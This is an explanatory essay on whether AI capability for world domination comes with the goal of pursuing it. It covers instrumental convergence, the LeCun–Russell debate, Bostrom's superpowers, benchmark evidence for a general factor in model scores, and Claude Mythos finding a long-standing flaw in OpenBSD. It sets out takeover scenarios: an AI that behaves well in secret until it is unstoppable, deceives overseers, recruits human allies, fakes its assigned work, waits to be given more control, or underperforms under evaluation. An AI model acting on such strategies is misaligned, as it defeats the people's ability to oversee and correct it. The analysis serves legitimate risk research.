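# Do the ability to dominate the world and the goal of doing so come together in an AI system?

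## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the world that humanity, acting together, could neither resist nor reverse. Nothing like it has happened, and researchers disagree widely about whether it could. They disagree about what abilities a system would need and how close current systems are to having them. They also disagree about goals, because a system that could take over might have no tendency to try. Arguments about AI often move from the claim that a system could take over to the claim that it would, and that step needs separate support.

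### How the question arose

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that an AI with harmless goals may still do harm. The paper, which appeared in a conference volume in early 2008, lists "drives" that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them, including protecting itself, guarding its goals against change and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the case around two theses in a 2012 paper and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any ultimate goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different ultimate goals would find the same means useful, including power.

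In 2019 several well-known AI researchers publicly debated this question, in an exchange transcribed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. It began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American essay in which Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people conflate intelligence with the drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered with a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that nobody capable of building such a machine would be stupid enough to give it that objective without safeguards.

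The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Russell said explicitly that his robot has no urge to dominate anyone, so there was little to dispute on the essay's main point. They disagreed about whether dangerous behaviour could arise without that urge, and whether designers could be relied on to prevent it. Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, tried to summarise both positions, then added that someone greedy for power might unleash a dangerous AI on purpose, a worry that had received little attention in the exchange.

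LeCun also complained that, with no visible path to autonomous machines of any real intelligence, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". That complaint no longer holds, because companies now sell AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. These agents work towards goals that users state in ordinary language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites researchers' estimate that the complexity of the software test tasks such agents could complete was doubling about every seven months.

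### Three claims

People who say that a very capable AI would be dangerous may have any of these in mind:

1. An AI good at dominating the world would be good at other tasks too. (Or the reverse: an AI good enough at other tasks would be able to dominate.)
2. An AI able to dominate the world would want to, for its own sake.
3. An AI able to dominate the world would seek to, because domination helps with something else it is after.

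The claim about skills has different implications in each direction, though neither direction shows what goals a system would have. If the ability to dominate brings general skill with it, a system without broad competence could not take over the world, so broad competence is the thing to watch for. It would be worse if general usefulness brought the ability to dominate, because developers could not sell a useful system without also building a dangerous one. Safety would then have to depend on the system's goals or on outside controls.

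If ability by itself produced a wish to dominate, trying to give AI systems good goals would be wasted effort, and the only remedy would be to stop making them more capable. If ability does not produce that wish, their goals are a separate matter, which training might shape well or badly.

The claim about means is the one that makes innocent-sounding goals worrying. If it is true, developers cannot assume that a system built to run a warehouse or prove theorems is safe, because the pursuit of power could follow from a purpose that never mentions it. If it is false, most errors in an AI's goals would do some harm and then somebody would fix them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates how much predictions of AI takeover depend on this claim. A system is *misaligned* when it has goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. By that standard,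 a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be far from disempowering humanity. Anyone who expects ordinary misalignment to lead to takeover needs to explain how it would.

One can accept any one of the claims and reject the others. For example, Russell's coffee robot argument is about means and doesn't depend on the robot wanting power.

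### Ability, goals and propensities

An *ability*, or capability, is what a system can bring about when someone directs it at a task, regardless of what it tends to do unprompted. A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) say that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use quotation marks to avoid assuming that models are agents. A model that fails a test may therefore lack the skill, or it may not have been "trying", and experiments have produced models that underperform when under evaluation. *General ability* is skill across many unlike tasks. A handyman who can mend the boiler, the roof and the car has some general ability, while an expert who can only tune pianos does not.

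A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards across varied circumstances. If a commuter takes the bus when the train is cancelled, and walks when the bus breaks down, getting to work is the goal. Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for its having a goal in this sense, and implies nothing about whether it has feelings. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a stricter condition for the systems that worry people most. He calls it "agentic planning", which means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, meets this condition, although its model of the world covers only the board. A thermostat does not meet it, and neither does a system that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it wrote the plan to bring something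 about.

Failures of ability and failures of goal can look alike from outside. Carlsmith gives the example of a system whose designers want it to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudges a share price, the fault is in its ability, not its goal. An employee who gives a bad presentation fails in the same way, but one who steals from the company may be doing very well at what they set out to do.

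People pursue a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps with something else. Someone saving for a house has saving as an instrumental goal and can stop if a relative gives them the house, but a miser, who saves for the sake of having the money, will not stop. Similarly, an AI could seek domination as an end or as a means, and this affects what would make it stop. The wish for power itself may also be more than one thing. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, follow human psychology in separating power as a value, which treats status and control over people or resources as desirable ends, from the need for power, a tendency to seek personal impact or control. They add that nobody has yet shown whether the distinction holds for artificial agents.

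A *propensity* is how often a system behaves in a given way when it is free to choose. Most cars can go far above the speed limit; how often a particular driver does it is a propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show that the difference from ability has a mathematical side. In the standard model of test performance, the chance of success on an item is

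$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of whoever takes the test, $b$ is the difficulty of the item, $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, both too much and too little can hurt, so they multiply two such curves:

$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

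Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when $\theta$ falls between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Suppose a system that does arithmetic correctly but prefers red things has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds \$100 and the blue pot \$101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds \$200, the preference has to be strong.

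A system can have a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, without having a goal. A nervous speaker says "um" constantly without trying to achieve anything by it. Similarly, if a model takes extra permissions in a fifth of its test runs, the test has measured a propensity. Determining whether the model has a goal takes further evidence, such as whether it still tries to get extra permissions when the easy route is blocked or the task changes.

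### Power-seeking and domination

Carlsmith treats power, roughly, as whatever is useful to many different agents for many different ends, such as money, computing capacity and influence over people. Nearly any job requires acquiring some power, since even an assistant editing a file needs access to it. *Power-seeking* is acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction beyond what the assigned task needs. For example, a tennis club's treasurer needs the bank password, but would be seeking power by changing it so that no successor could take over the account.

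Plenty of misaligned behaviour involves none of this. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of them because of a flaw in its objectives. That could be very harmful, but the AI uses only the control it already has and doesn't try to stop the engineers who come to fix it. It would be a different kind of case if the AI broke into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted removal from the grid.

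*Domination*, or takeover, means control over the world that the rest of humanity together could not resist or reverse. A bully who runs a playground does not dominate it in this sense if the other children could band together to stop the bully, or a teacher could step in. Official documents more often use the term "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. This term is broader than domination, because a program that copied itself around the internet faster than anyone could delete it would be out of control but might not govern anything.

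### Four combinations

An AI system can have the ability to dominate the world, the goal of doing so, both, or neither. "Goal" here covers seeking domination as an end or as a means to something else.

| | Domination is among its goals | Domination is not among its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Able to dominate | Takeover by the system itself is a live danger | No danger from its own aims, but people could use it to dominate others |
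| Not able to dominate | Attempts fail, perhaps after local damage, and may serve as a warning | An ordinary tool, with ordinary faults |

An AI system's own aims could lead it to take over the world only if it had both the ability to do so and the goal of doing so. Takeover is an unusual technological risk because it depends on the system being competent, whereas most machines are dangerous when they work badly. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) therefore classes it as a "competence harm". It points out that people who worry about AI making mistakes welcome anything that makes it more reliable, while people who worry about takeover may not, unless specific countermeasures come with it. Evaluators have begun to assess the ability and the goal separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the capabilities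 that would let a system undermine human control from how often, and why, systems use them. It judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, but it took that judgement from the *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence stops before December 2025.

A system's combination of ability and goal can change. A goal that is harmless because the system is too weak to achieve it stops being harmless if developers improve the system's skills without changing the goal.

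Misuse needs only the ability. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by who or what causes them, and in misuse the cause is a person: the AI may work exactly as its makers designed it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the point schematically as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X),$$

which means that what a user can accomplish with AI depends on the user's own capability, the AI's, and whatever outside access $X$ the two have between them. The formula has no numbers behind it, and assistance does not always help. But it does show why the machine's share of the ability could be smaller in misuse than in a takeover of its own. A would-be dictator brings the goal and may also bring an army, a bank account and loyal staff. The AI's own tendencies still count for something, since a model that reliably refused to help would be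 a poor instrument. Grey and Segerie also describe systemic risks, such as a whole society's slide into dependence on AI, which nobody intends and which fit none of the four boxes.

### Where skills and goals could enter a language model

Most of the systems in this debate are now built around language models, which developers train in stages. In pre-training, a neural network (a large web of simple computing units) learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. The model gains most of its broad knowledge and many of its skills at this stage. It could also acquire goals, at least in outline, because human writing is full of people pursuing aims, and predicting that writing well requires capturing how they go about it. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of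 good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others according to human ratings or automatic checks on work such as mathematics and code. This sharpens skills, and it is also the most likely place for lasting goals to form, because it strengthens whatever tendencies earned the reward. Those may not be the tendencies developers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the mathematical objectives of training often capture only part of what developers intend. When the model is in use, written instructions from the company and the user give it a goal for the task at hand, while tools and memory extend what it can do. Anyone with access can read those instructions, but nobody can yet read the weights well enough to list the goals that training has left there.

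## Which abilities a takeover would need, and whether they imply others

Suppose an AI system tried to take over the world, either because a person directed it to or because of goals it picked up in training. The abilities it would need depend a great deal on who is trying to stop it.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom gave a chapter of *Superintelligence* to the abilities that would matter most. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to that chapter, lists six:

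- *Intelligence amplification*: making itself more intelligent.
- *Strategising*: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- *Social manipulation*: winning support, talking its way out of human control, and steering what people do.
- *Hacking*: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, or escaping over a network.
- *Technology research*: creating weapons, surveillance or space transport.
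- *Economic productivity*: earning money to pay for the rest.

Bostrom calls such an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A program that hacks better than any individual human has no hacking superpower if the world's security teams, using their own software, can still keep it out. A program that had the superpower could also lose it without getting worse, if those teams improved.

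Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that an AI would compete against humans with the best tools of the day, including AI tools that have no aims of their own, and that people often overlook this. An AI artist acting on its own initiative would have been far faster than a human illustrator in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who had image generators. Some tasks also leave little room to outperform humans. No machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Grace guesses that there is plenty of room overall. But in a contest the other side responds, so much better advertising, for example, might soon meet much better resistance to it.

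A takeover would require broad abilities largely because people would oppose it. Bostrom imagines an agent that has no rivals, is never at odds with itself, and is patient and careful about risks to its existence. Such an agent could eventually spread through much of the reachable universe with only human-level intelligence, or with some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas.

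A system wouldn't need all six superpowers at the start. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that increasingly helps them improve it. Once it does most of that work itself, it develops whichever superpowers it lacks. It then prepares in secret, behaving well for as long as it needs to, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it.

Bostrom observes that humans dominate other animals because of a fairly small addition to their mental abilities. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of the book quoted by the reading group, replied that a much larger growth in brains came before humans and brought no such power. He suggested that a superintelligent machine might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not dominant. Grace instead attributes human dominance to people sharing and accumulating their discoveries. A genius in the Stone Age might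 struggle all day for a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. On this view, we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to produce what a whole society produces.

### Many ordinary copies

AI systems might, however, be as numerous as the people in a society. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that machines with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. He imagined that around 2036 someone builds the first system that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. If training takes as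 much computing as running one copy for 300 million years, the same computing could run 300 million copies for one year.

Karnofsky's own estimate was "several hundred million" copies. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

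Karnofsky expected that switching off the servers would make things harder for the AIs but would not stop them. They might recruit human allies, through deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment later, and have those allies rent property and servers in their own names. Or they might pretend to do their assigned work while using a company's machines for something else. He thought they would mostly behave well until they saw a real chance of success, just as people who want a revolution avoid isolated, doomed attacks.

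Karnofsky's argument depends on the AIs coordinating with each other against humanity. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reply on a discussion forum, objects that this assumes fluid and perhaps superhuman coordination across the whole population. The objection has force, because a shared grievance would not be enough to let a hundred million people act together. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than people do, since they would have the same training and could exchange text almost instantly, but they would still have to divide up the work, keep it secret and notice when one of them had made a mistake. Karnofsky also guessed that many of the obstacles would be in coordination, for instance between AIs at different companies. He said this in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025,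 after he had joined the AI company Anthropic. He still thought humanity would be in great trouble if nearly all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

So many copies of an AI can make up for a lack of genius, but not for a narrow range of abilities. Three hundred million copies of a chess program could still only play chess, whereas each of Karnofsky's copies can already do the work of a scientist, a software engineer or a trader.

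### From domination to general competence

This suggests an argument that anything able to dominate the world would be good at much else:

1. Taking over the world requires many unlike skills.
2. Opponents adapt, so a fixed set of memorised routines would fail.
3. A successful system must therefore be able to learn unfamiliar domains as it meets them.
4. A system that can do that would be good at many tasks that have nothing to do with takeover.

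The conclusion is about what the system could learn. The system might never have written a sonnet or filled in a tax return, but it would quickly learn to do either if someone directed it to. Whether it would choose to learn them depends on its goals. Each of the four systems below is a possible counterexample, because it seems to get a long way towards domination with a narrow set of skills.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, as the European powers before the First World War, negotiate freely and then move their armies and fleets. Players need allies to get far, but only one can win outright and promises aren't binding, so the game plausibly exercises skills that a takeover would need. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, the first AI to play Diplomacy at human level using ordinary conversation. *Meta AI announces Cicero* describes a language model joined to a planning system.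 Cicero infers the other players' intentions from what they say and writes messages to further its own plans. By Meta's figures, it played 40 online games against 82 people, sent an average of 130 messages a game, and scored more than double the human average.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) found that Cicero's strength at Diplomacy was mainly tactics, not persuasion. In about two dozen games against people, including top players, Cicero won nearly all of them. But the humans could reliably tell which player was the machine, and it deceived and persuaded less than they did. The researchers also had Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself, in which only three of the seven copies could send messages. The best form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 extra supply centres (the territories that count towards victory), with a margin of error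 that included zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. The study shows that a system can do very well at a game of alliances without the social skill that the game seems to demand. It doesn't show that talk is worthless in Diplomacy, because copies of Cicero may be harder to persuade than people are.

Cicero also went beyond repeating human routines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports the observations of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it. He saw Cicero learn to exploit features of the negotiation phase. He also saw Diplodocus, a sister system for the version of the game without messages, once move into an Austrian home territory early on, which experienced players often treat as an act of war, and finish the game in an extremely strong position. Both systems were inventive, but only within Diplomacy. So, at least in games, the ability to adapt doesn't imply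 the ability to learn new domains. It's less clear whether this holds in the world at large, because Cicero's opponents could act only within the game. People who are losing to a machine online can cut the cables, pass a law or send in soldiers, and a system would have to cope with each new domain to beat them.

General systems can also play Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had ordinary language models play it with no special training. The models made promises, schemed and betrayed one another, though the game's software rejected between 6 and 14% of their orders as invalid. An observer can therefore infer little about a system's breadth from its skill at Diplomacy without knowing how it acquired that skill.

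An AI that could only buy and sell shares might do it so well that it came to own a large part of the world's wealth. Readers discussing *Superintelligence 8* disagreed about how much this would matter. Some thought it would give enormous leverage to the AI's owners, who could spend the money on research into more general AI. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it let one trader dominate them to that degree. The AI would keep its wealth only as long as other people honoured its shares.

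Turning money into control requires someone to hire engineers, bribe officials or buy weapons, and to keep hold of the results when governments object. If the AI's human owners do this, they supply every ability needed except making the money. An AI that did it itself would need abilities beyond trading. One reader was more worried by an AI that ran a shipping business, because it would already know how to get things done in the physical world.

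A system skilled only at AI research is a harder case. Bostrom argued that for a system able to raise its own intelligence, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach". It could write new modules for social skill or political judgement when it needed them. Such a system would be narrow when its developers first tested it and broad by the time it took over. A system able to dominate the world would therefore still be generally competent, but its developers would get less warning than that suggests. If they tested the original system for skill at persuasion or hacking, they might find none and conclude that they were safe.

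How quickly such a system could gain other abilities depends on what learning them requires, and better algorithms do not supply experience that nobody has recorded. Grace notes that people learn much of what they know by copying habits, working alongside others, and using objects such as factories that embody know-how their owners could not write down. An AI might get that kind of knowledge too, but only if people gave it the same opportunities. It would also need to notice its mistakes. A system convinced that the earth is flat could become much better at reasoning and use that skill to explain away the evidence.

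An AI that could design a devastating pathogen and do little else is the best counterexample to the claim that opponents adapt, since they might have no time to. But destroying humanity is not the same as dominating it. If the AI killed everyone, it would soon need electricity and spare parts, and supplying them would take broad skills that it lacks in this example. An AI that did not need to survive could cause a catastrophe without being able to run anything afterwards.

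Blackmail comes closer to domination, because a threat can work without being carried out. But to stay in charge by threats for years, a system would have to judge which governments were bluffing and stop anyone from developing a vaccine or finding its servers, which takes strategic skill. Someone would also have to turn the design into a weapon, test it and spread it. A human accomplice with a laboratory could do this, in which case the danger is misuse.

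The argument is fairly convincing when applied to lasting control over people who resist. But it isn't a good reason to worry less about narrow systems, which could do terrible damage, give their owners a great advantage, or develop into broader systems.

### From useful work to takeover

The converse question, whether a system that can do most valuable work could also take over, matters more to anyone who wants to use AI. A spectacular result on one kind of task does not answer this question. Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455, and points out that it might have special-purpose algorithms that answer test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else".

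A better argument starts from the work companies want done. They would pay for an AI that can plan strategy, negotiate, find security holes, do original research and run a large organisation, which is close to Bostrom's list. Outwitting competitors in an established industry is much more like outwitting governments than playing chess is, and it is also practice for outwitting governments, since competitors adapt.

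Sceptics reply that developers correct only the mistakes that cause them problems. Bobby Fischer was a world chess champion who believed wild conspiracy theories, and these did not harm his chess. Similarly, the developers of an AI that manages a paperclip factory would not correct its mistakes about foreign policy. Machines quickly became superhuman at Go because they could play millions of games against themselves, but nobody can practise running a secret worldwide conspiracy millions of times. Self-driving cars may be a better guide, because a takeover would consist almost entirely of rare events. The cars took far longer to develop than expected, partly because they kept failing when rare events happened on real roads.

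Sceptics then distinguish two capability thresholds. A system above the lower one could escape its developers' control and attempt a takeover, and a system above the higher one would succeed. If the thresholds are far apart, many systems should cross the lower one before any crosses the higher. Some of them would try and fail, and each failure would teach people what to watch for and make the next attempt harder. A system could wait until it was stronger, but its rivals could also grow stronger in the meantime. If it expected a newer AI with different goals to overtake it within a year, it might act now despite poor odds because it expected to lose its chance by waiting.

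Nobody knows how far apart the thresholds are. In some fields AI has gone from ordinary human skill to superhuman skill within months, and if the same happened with the skills needed for takeover, there might be few or no warnings. How people would respond to a failed attempt also matters, since a small incident might lead to strict controls or only to a software patch.

### A plan with five steps

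Some invented numbers show why one gap in a system's skills could matter so much. Suppose a takeover requires five steps in a row, such as escaping, earning money, recruiting helpers, building a weapon and holding off the response. If each has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the chance that they all do is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

If the system is badly flawed at one of them, and its chance there is only 10%, the chance for the whole plan falls to

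$$0.9^4 \times 0.1 \approx 0.066,$$

or about 7%. A system that looks excellent in four areas out of five has gone from better than even to very unlikely.

But the system may be able to try the weak step more than once. If its chance on each try is $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. Ten tries at 10% give 65%, which brings the whole plan back up to 43%. This assumes that nobody notices the nine or so failures. Suppose instead that each failure has a chance $d$ of exposing the plan and ending it. The system keeps trying until it either succeeds or is caught, so its chance of getting past the weak step is

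$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

With $p$ at 10% and $d$ at 50%, that comes to 18%, even with unlimited tries.

The system could also hire an expert for the weak step. If that raises the step's chance of success to 80%, the whole plan has a 52% chance. A one-in-five risk that the expert goes to the police would lower that to 42%.

| What happens at the weak step | Chance of passing it | Chance for the whole plan |
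|---|---|---|
| The system is as good there as elsewhere | 90% | 59% |
| It is badly flawed and gets one try | 10% | 7% |
| It gets ten tries and nobody notices the failures | 65% | 43% |
| It gets unlimited tries, but half of all failures expose it | 18% | 12% |
| It hires an expert who stays loyal | 80% | 52% |
| It hires an expert, with a one-in-five risk of betrayal | 64% | 42% |

Retries help only if the failures are due to chance. If a 10% chance of success means a 10% chance that the system's whole approach is sound, then when the first try fails, the tenth will fail for the same reason. Using copies of a single model doesn't help much, because they have the same blind spots.

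The 90% figures are conditional on the earlier steps having worked. If 90% were instead each step's chance of success considered alone, the chance of passing all five could be as high as 90%, because one underlying ability might determine whether the system passes all of them or none. However the steps are linked, a plan can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, so it matters a lot whether a general system would really have such a gap.

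### Learning, waiting and hiring

People who expect useful AI to be dangerous have three answers to the sceptics. The most direct is that a capable system would learn the skills it lacks, just as clever people can often learn a new subject from books without a teacher. A system that understood its own situation would know that it had never run a conspiracy. It could then choose a plan that relied on its strengths, or get people to train it in the missing skills.

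Some gaps in general models' abilities are easy to fix once found. The language models in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games wasted many turns leaving their armies in place. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to encourage attack, one small model went from winning three games in ten to nine in ten, with no further training. But people found that flaw after watching many games. A system planning in secret would have to find its own flaws, including the worst ones, which are those it doesn't suspect.

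The system might also wait. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said that in many ways an AI's best strategy is to do nothing and be as helpful, honest and harmless as it can, while people put it in charge of more and more and make it more capable themselves. An AI that waited would not need to escape or build a hidden base, which are the most error-prone steps of the plan. It would also give none of the warnings that the two-threshold argument depends on.

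One weakness of the plan is that the system must expect that its goals will survive years of retraining and that no successor will replace it. Another is that people must keep handing over control, and Grace gives reasons why they might not: an AI's wages go to its owners, it has no legal rights, and as long as nobody can verify its values, employers have a reason to prefer a person with good software wherever trust matters.

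An AI system can fill gaps in its abilities quickly by hiring help, as the calculation shows. A system that can pay, persuade or threaten specialists also needs fewer skills of its own to take over. It still needs good judgement about people, and each new recruit could reveal the plan.

### Excellent at science, poor at takeover

Some researchers hope for an AI that is superb at science but comparatively bad at taking over the world. People have the opposite profile. Evolution shaped them to live among, cooperate with and compete against other people, and they dominated the planet long before any of them could do calculus. An AI trained largely on mathematics and laboratory science might instead be better at science than at gaining power. It could then help to cure diseases, or work out how to make later AI systems safe, before it was capable of a successful takeover.

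However, an AI's skill at strategy should be compared with that of its opponents, rather than with its own skill at science. Suppose an AI is a hundred times better than the best human teams at chemistry and three times better at strategy. It is comparatively weak at strategy, but still better at it than anyone who might oppose it. The hope therefore applies only from when a system becomes good enough at science to be useful until even its weaker abilities are strong enough for a takeover. Karnofsky thinks that even a few months with AI of roughly human level could yield "millions of person-years" of work, some of which could go into safety research. He argues that to get that work safely, people should concentrate on making takeover very hard at that stage.

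The period might also be short, or never come, because difficult science takes more than calculation. Someone has to choose the problem, raise the money, run a project for years and change course when it fails. An AI that did all of that would have practised many of the skills on Bostrom's list. If people kept control of the planning and the budget and gave the AI only well-defined questions, the period might last longer, though the research would be slower.

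Developers could also leave gaps on purpose, for example by keeping detailed knowledge of dangerous biology out of a system that does not need it. A customer who wants help with contracts would lose nothing. But other companies could still build models without those gaps, and some customers want the dangerous skills. A vaccine laboratory needs the biology, and a firm that tests its clients' computer security needs an AI that can break into computers.

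## Whether dangerous and useful skills come together in current AI

Developers and independent testers publish scores for hundreds of AI models, which give some evidence of how strongly different skills go together. If models that are good at one thing are usually good at everything, a company can't easily build one that is excellent at science but useless at hacking. The evidence is indirect because nobody has a test of the ability to take over the world, but some tests measure skills that would help, such as breaking into computers and changing people's minds.

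### One factor behind many scores

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks that testers use to compare models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, measured how similarly 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation was almost as high for two benchmarks of different kinds (median 0.68) as for two of the same kind, such as two on mathematics (median 0.79).

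Psychologists have known a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman proposed that a single "general intelligence" lay behind the scores. To measure how much a set of scores has in common, a researcher first rescales the tests so that each has the same spread. The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ from one another as much as possible. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and it serves as an estimate of the common factor. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, its share of the total variation is

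$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

With an average correlation of 0.71, the share is 77%. It would be 20% for five unrelated tests and 100% for five tests that ranked the models identically.

A single factor accounts for most of the variation in recent models' benchmark scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) put its share at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, science and code. In people, the share is typically 40 to 60%. Using a related method, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The figure was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), though up to two further factors were also distinguishable from chance. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83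 models in six creative domains, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation.

The lowest estimate is Epoch AI's. Its Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model, and that score predicts results on the individual benchmarks well. But when Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the underlying data, the first component captured only about half of the variation. This is probably because the benchmarks are more diverse, including tests of operating a computer, playing a factory-building game and answering questions about videos.

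### Why the scores rise together

Part of the common factor in AI models' skills could simply be the passage of time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything, so two skills can be correlated across models even if neither contributes to the other. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age.

Krakauer tried to remove that part by comparing each model's score with the score predicted from its release date. Release date accounted for 47 to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After this adjustment, models that did better than expected on one test still tended to do so on the others. The common factor's share fell from 90 to 77%, so time explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

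Money could explain much of the rest. At any given time, a rich company can buy more computing power than its rivals, and more specialised training data for every skill that customers want. Companies also train their models to do well on famous benchmarks, while people usually can't prepare as thoroughly for an ordinary intelligence test. Models from different companies also learn from much the same internet text. Any of these would make scores rise together even if learning mathematics didn't improve a model's coding.

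Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability underlies all the benchmark scores, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the skills are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

There is weak evidence for the contingent world. Besides the common factor, Epoch AI found a second, much weaker component, on which models score highly if they are good at using software tools but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding and tool use. If a single ability determined all the scores, this emphasis should not have produced such a pattern. However, the second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise.

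Krakauer also reports that the common factor weakened after September 2024, when companies began to release models specialised in long reasoning. It accounted for 64% of the variation in these models' scores on four benchmarks, down from 92% in the previous year. But the 64% figure is based on four models, far too few to establish a trend.

If the link between dangerous and useful skills is contingent, a company could decline to teach its models to hack and lose little elsewhere, but if the link is deep, its models would learn to hack anyway. Finding out which is true requires cases where a model gained a dangerous skill that nobody set out to teach, or where somebody tried to remove such a skill, because correlations can't settle the question.

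### Hacking

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose hacking skills it considered too dangerous for a public release. Instead it gave access to companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws. The company says it did not set out to make the model good at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

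One of the flaws the model found shows why that is plausible. It had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of each reported stretch was sensible but didn't check the start, an omission that seemed harmless. A second mistake could crash the machine, but only if the start was below one number and also above a larger one. A start about two billion places away meets these seemingly contradictory conditions because the computer stores the numbers in a way that wraps round, like the mileage counter in an old car. An attacker could therefore crash the machine remotely.

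Finding this flaw took careful reading, an understanding of how computers store numbers, and the patience to check whether a seemingly impossible case could occur. A good programmer uses the same skills to fix a bug. The researchers gave the model the source code and a request that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model then read the code, formed guesses, ran the software to test them, and tried again. It would be very hard to train a model that could fix such flaws but not find them.

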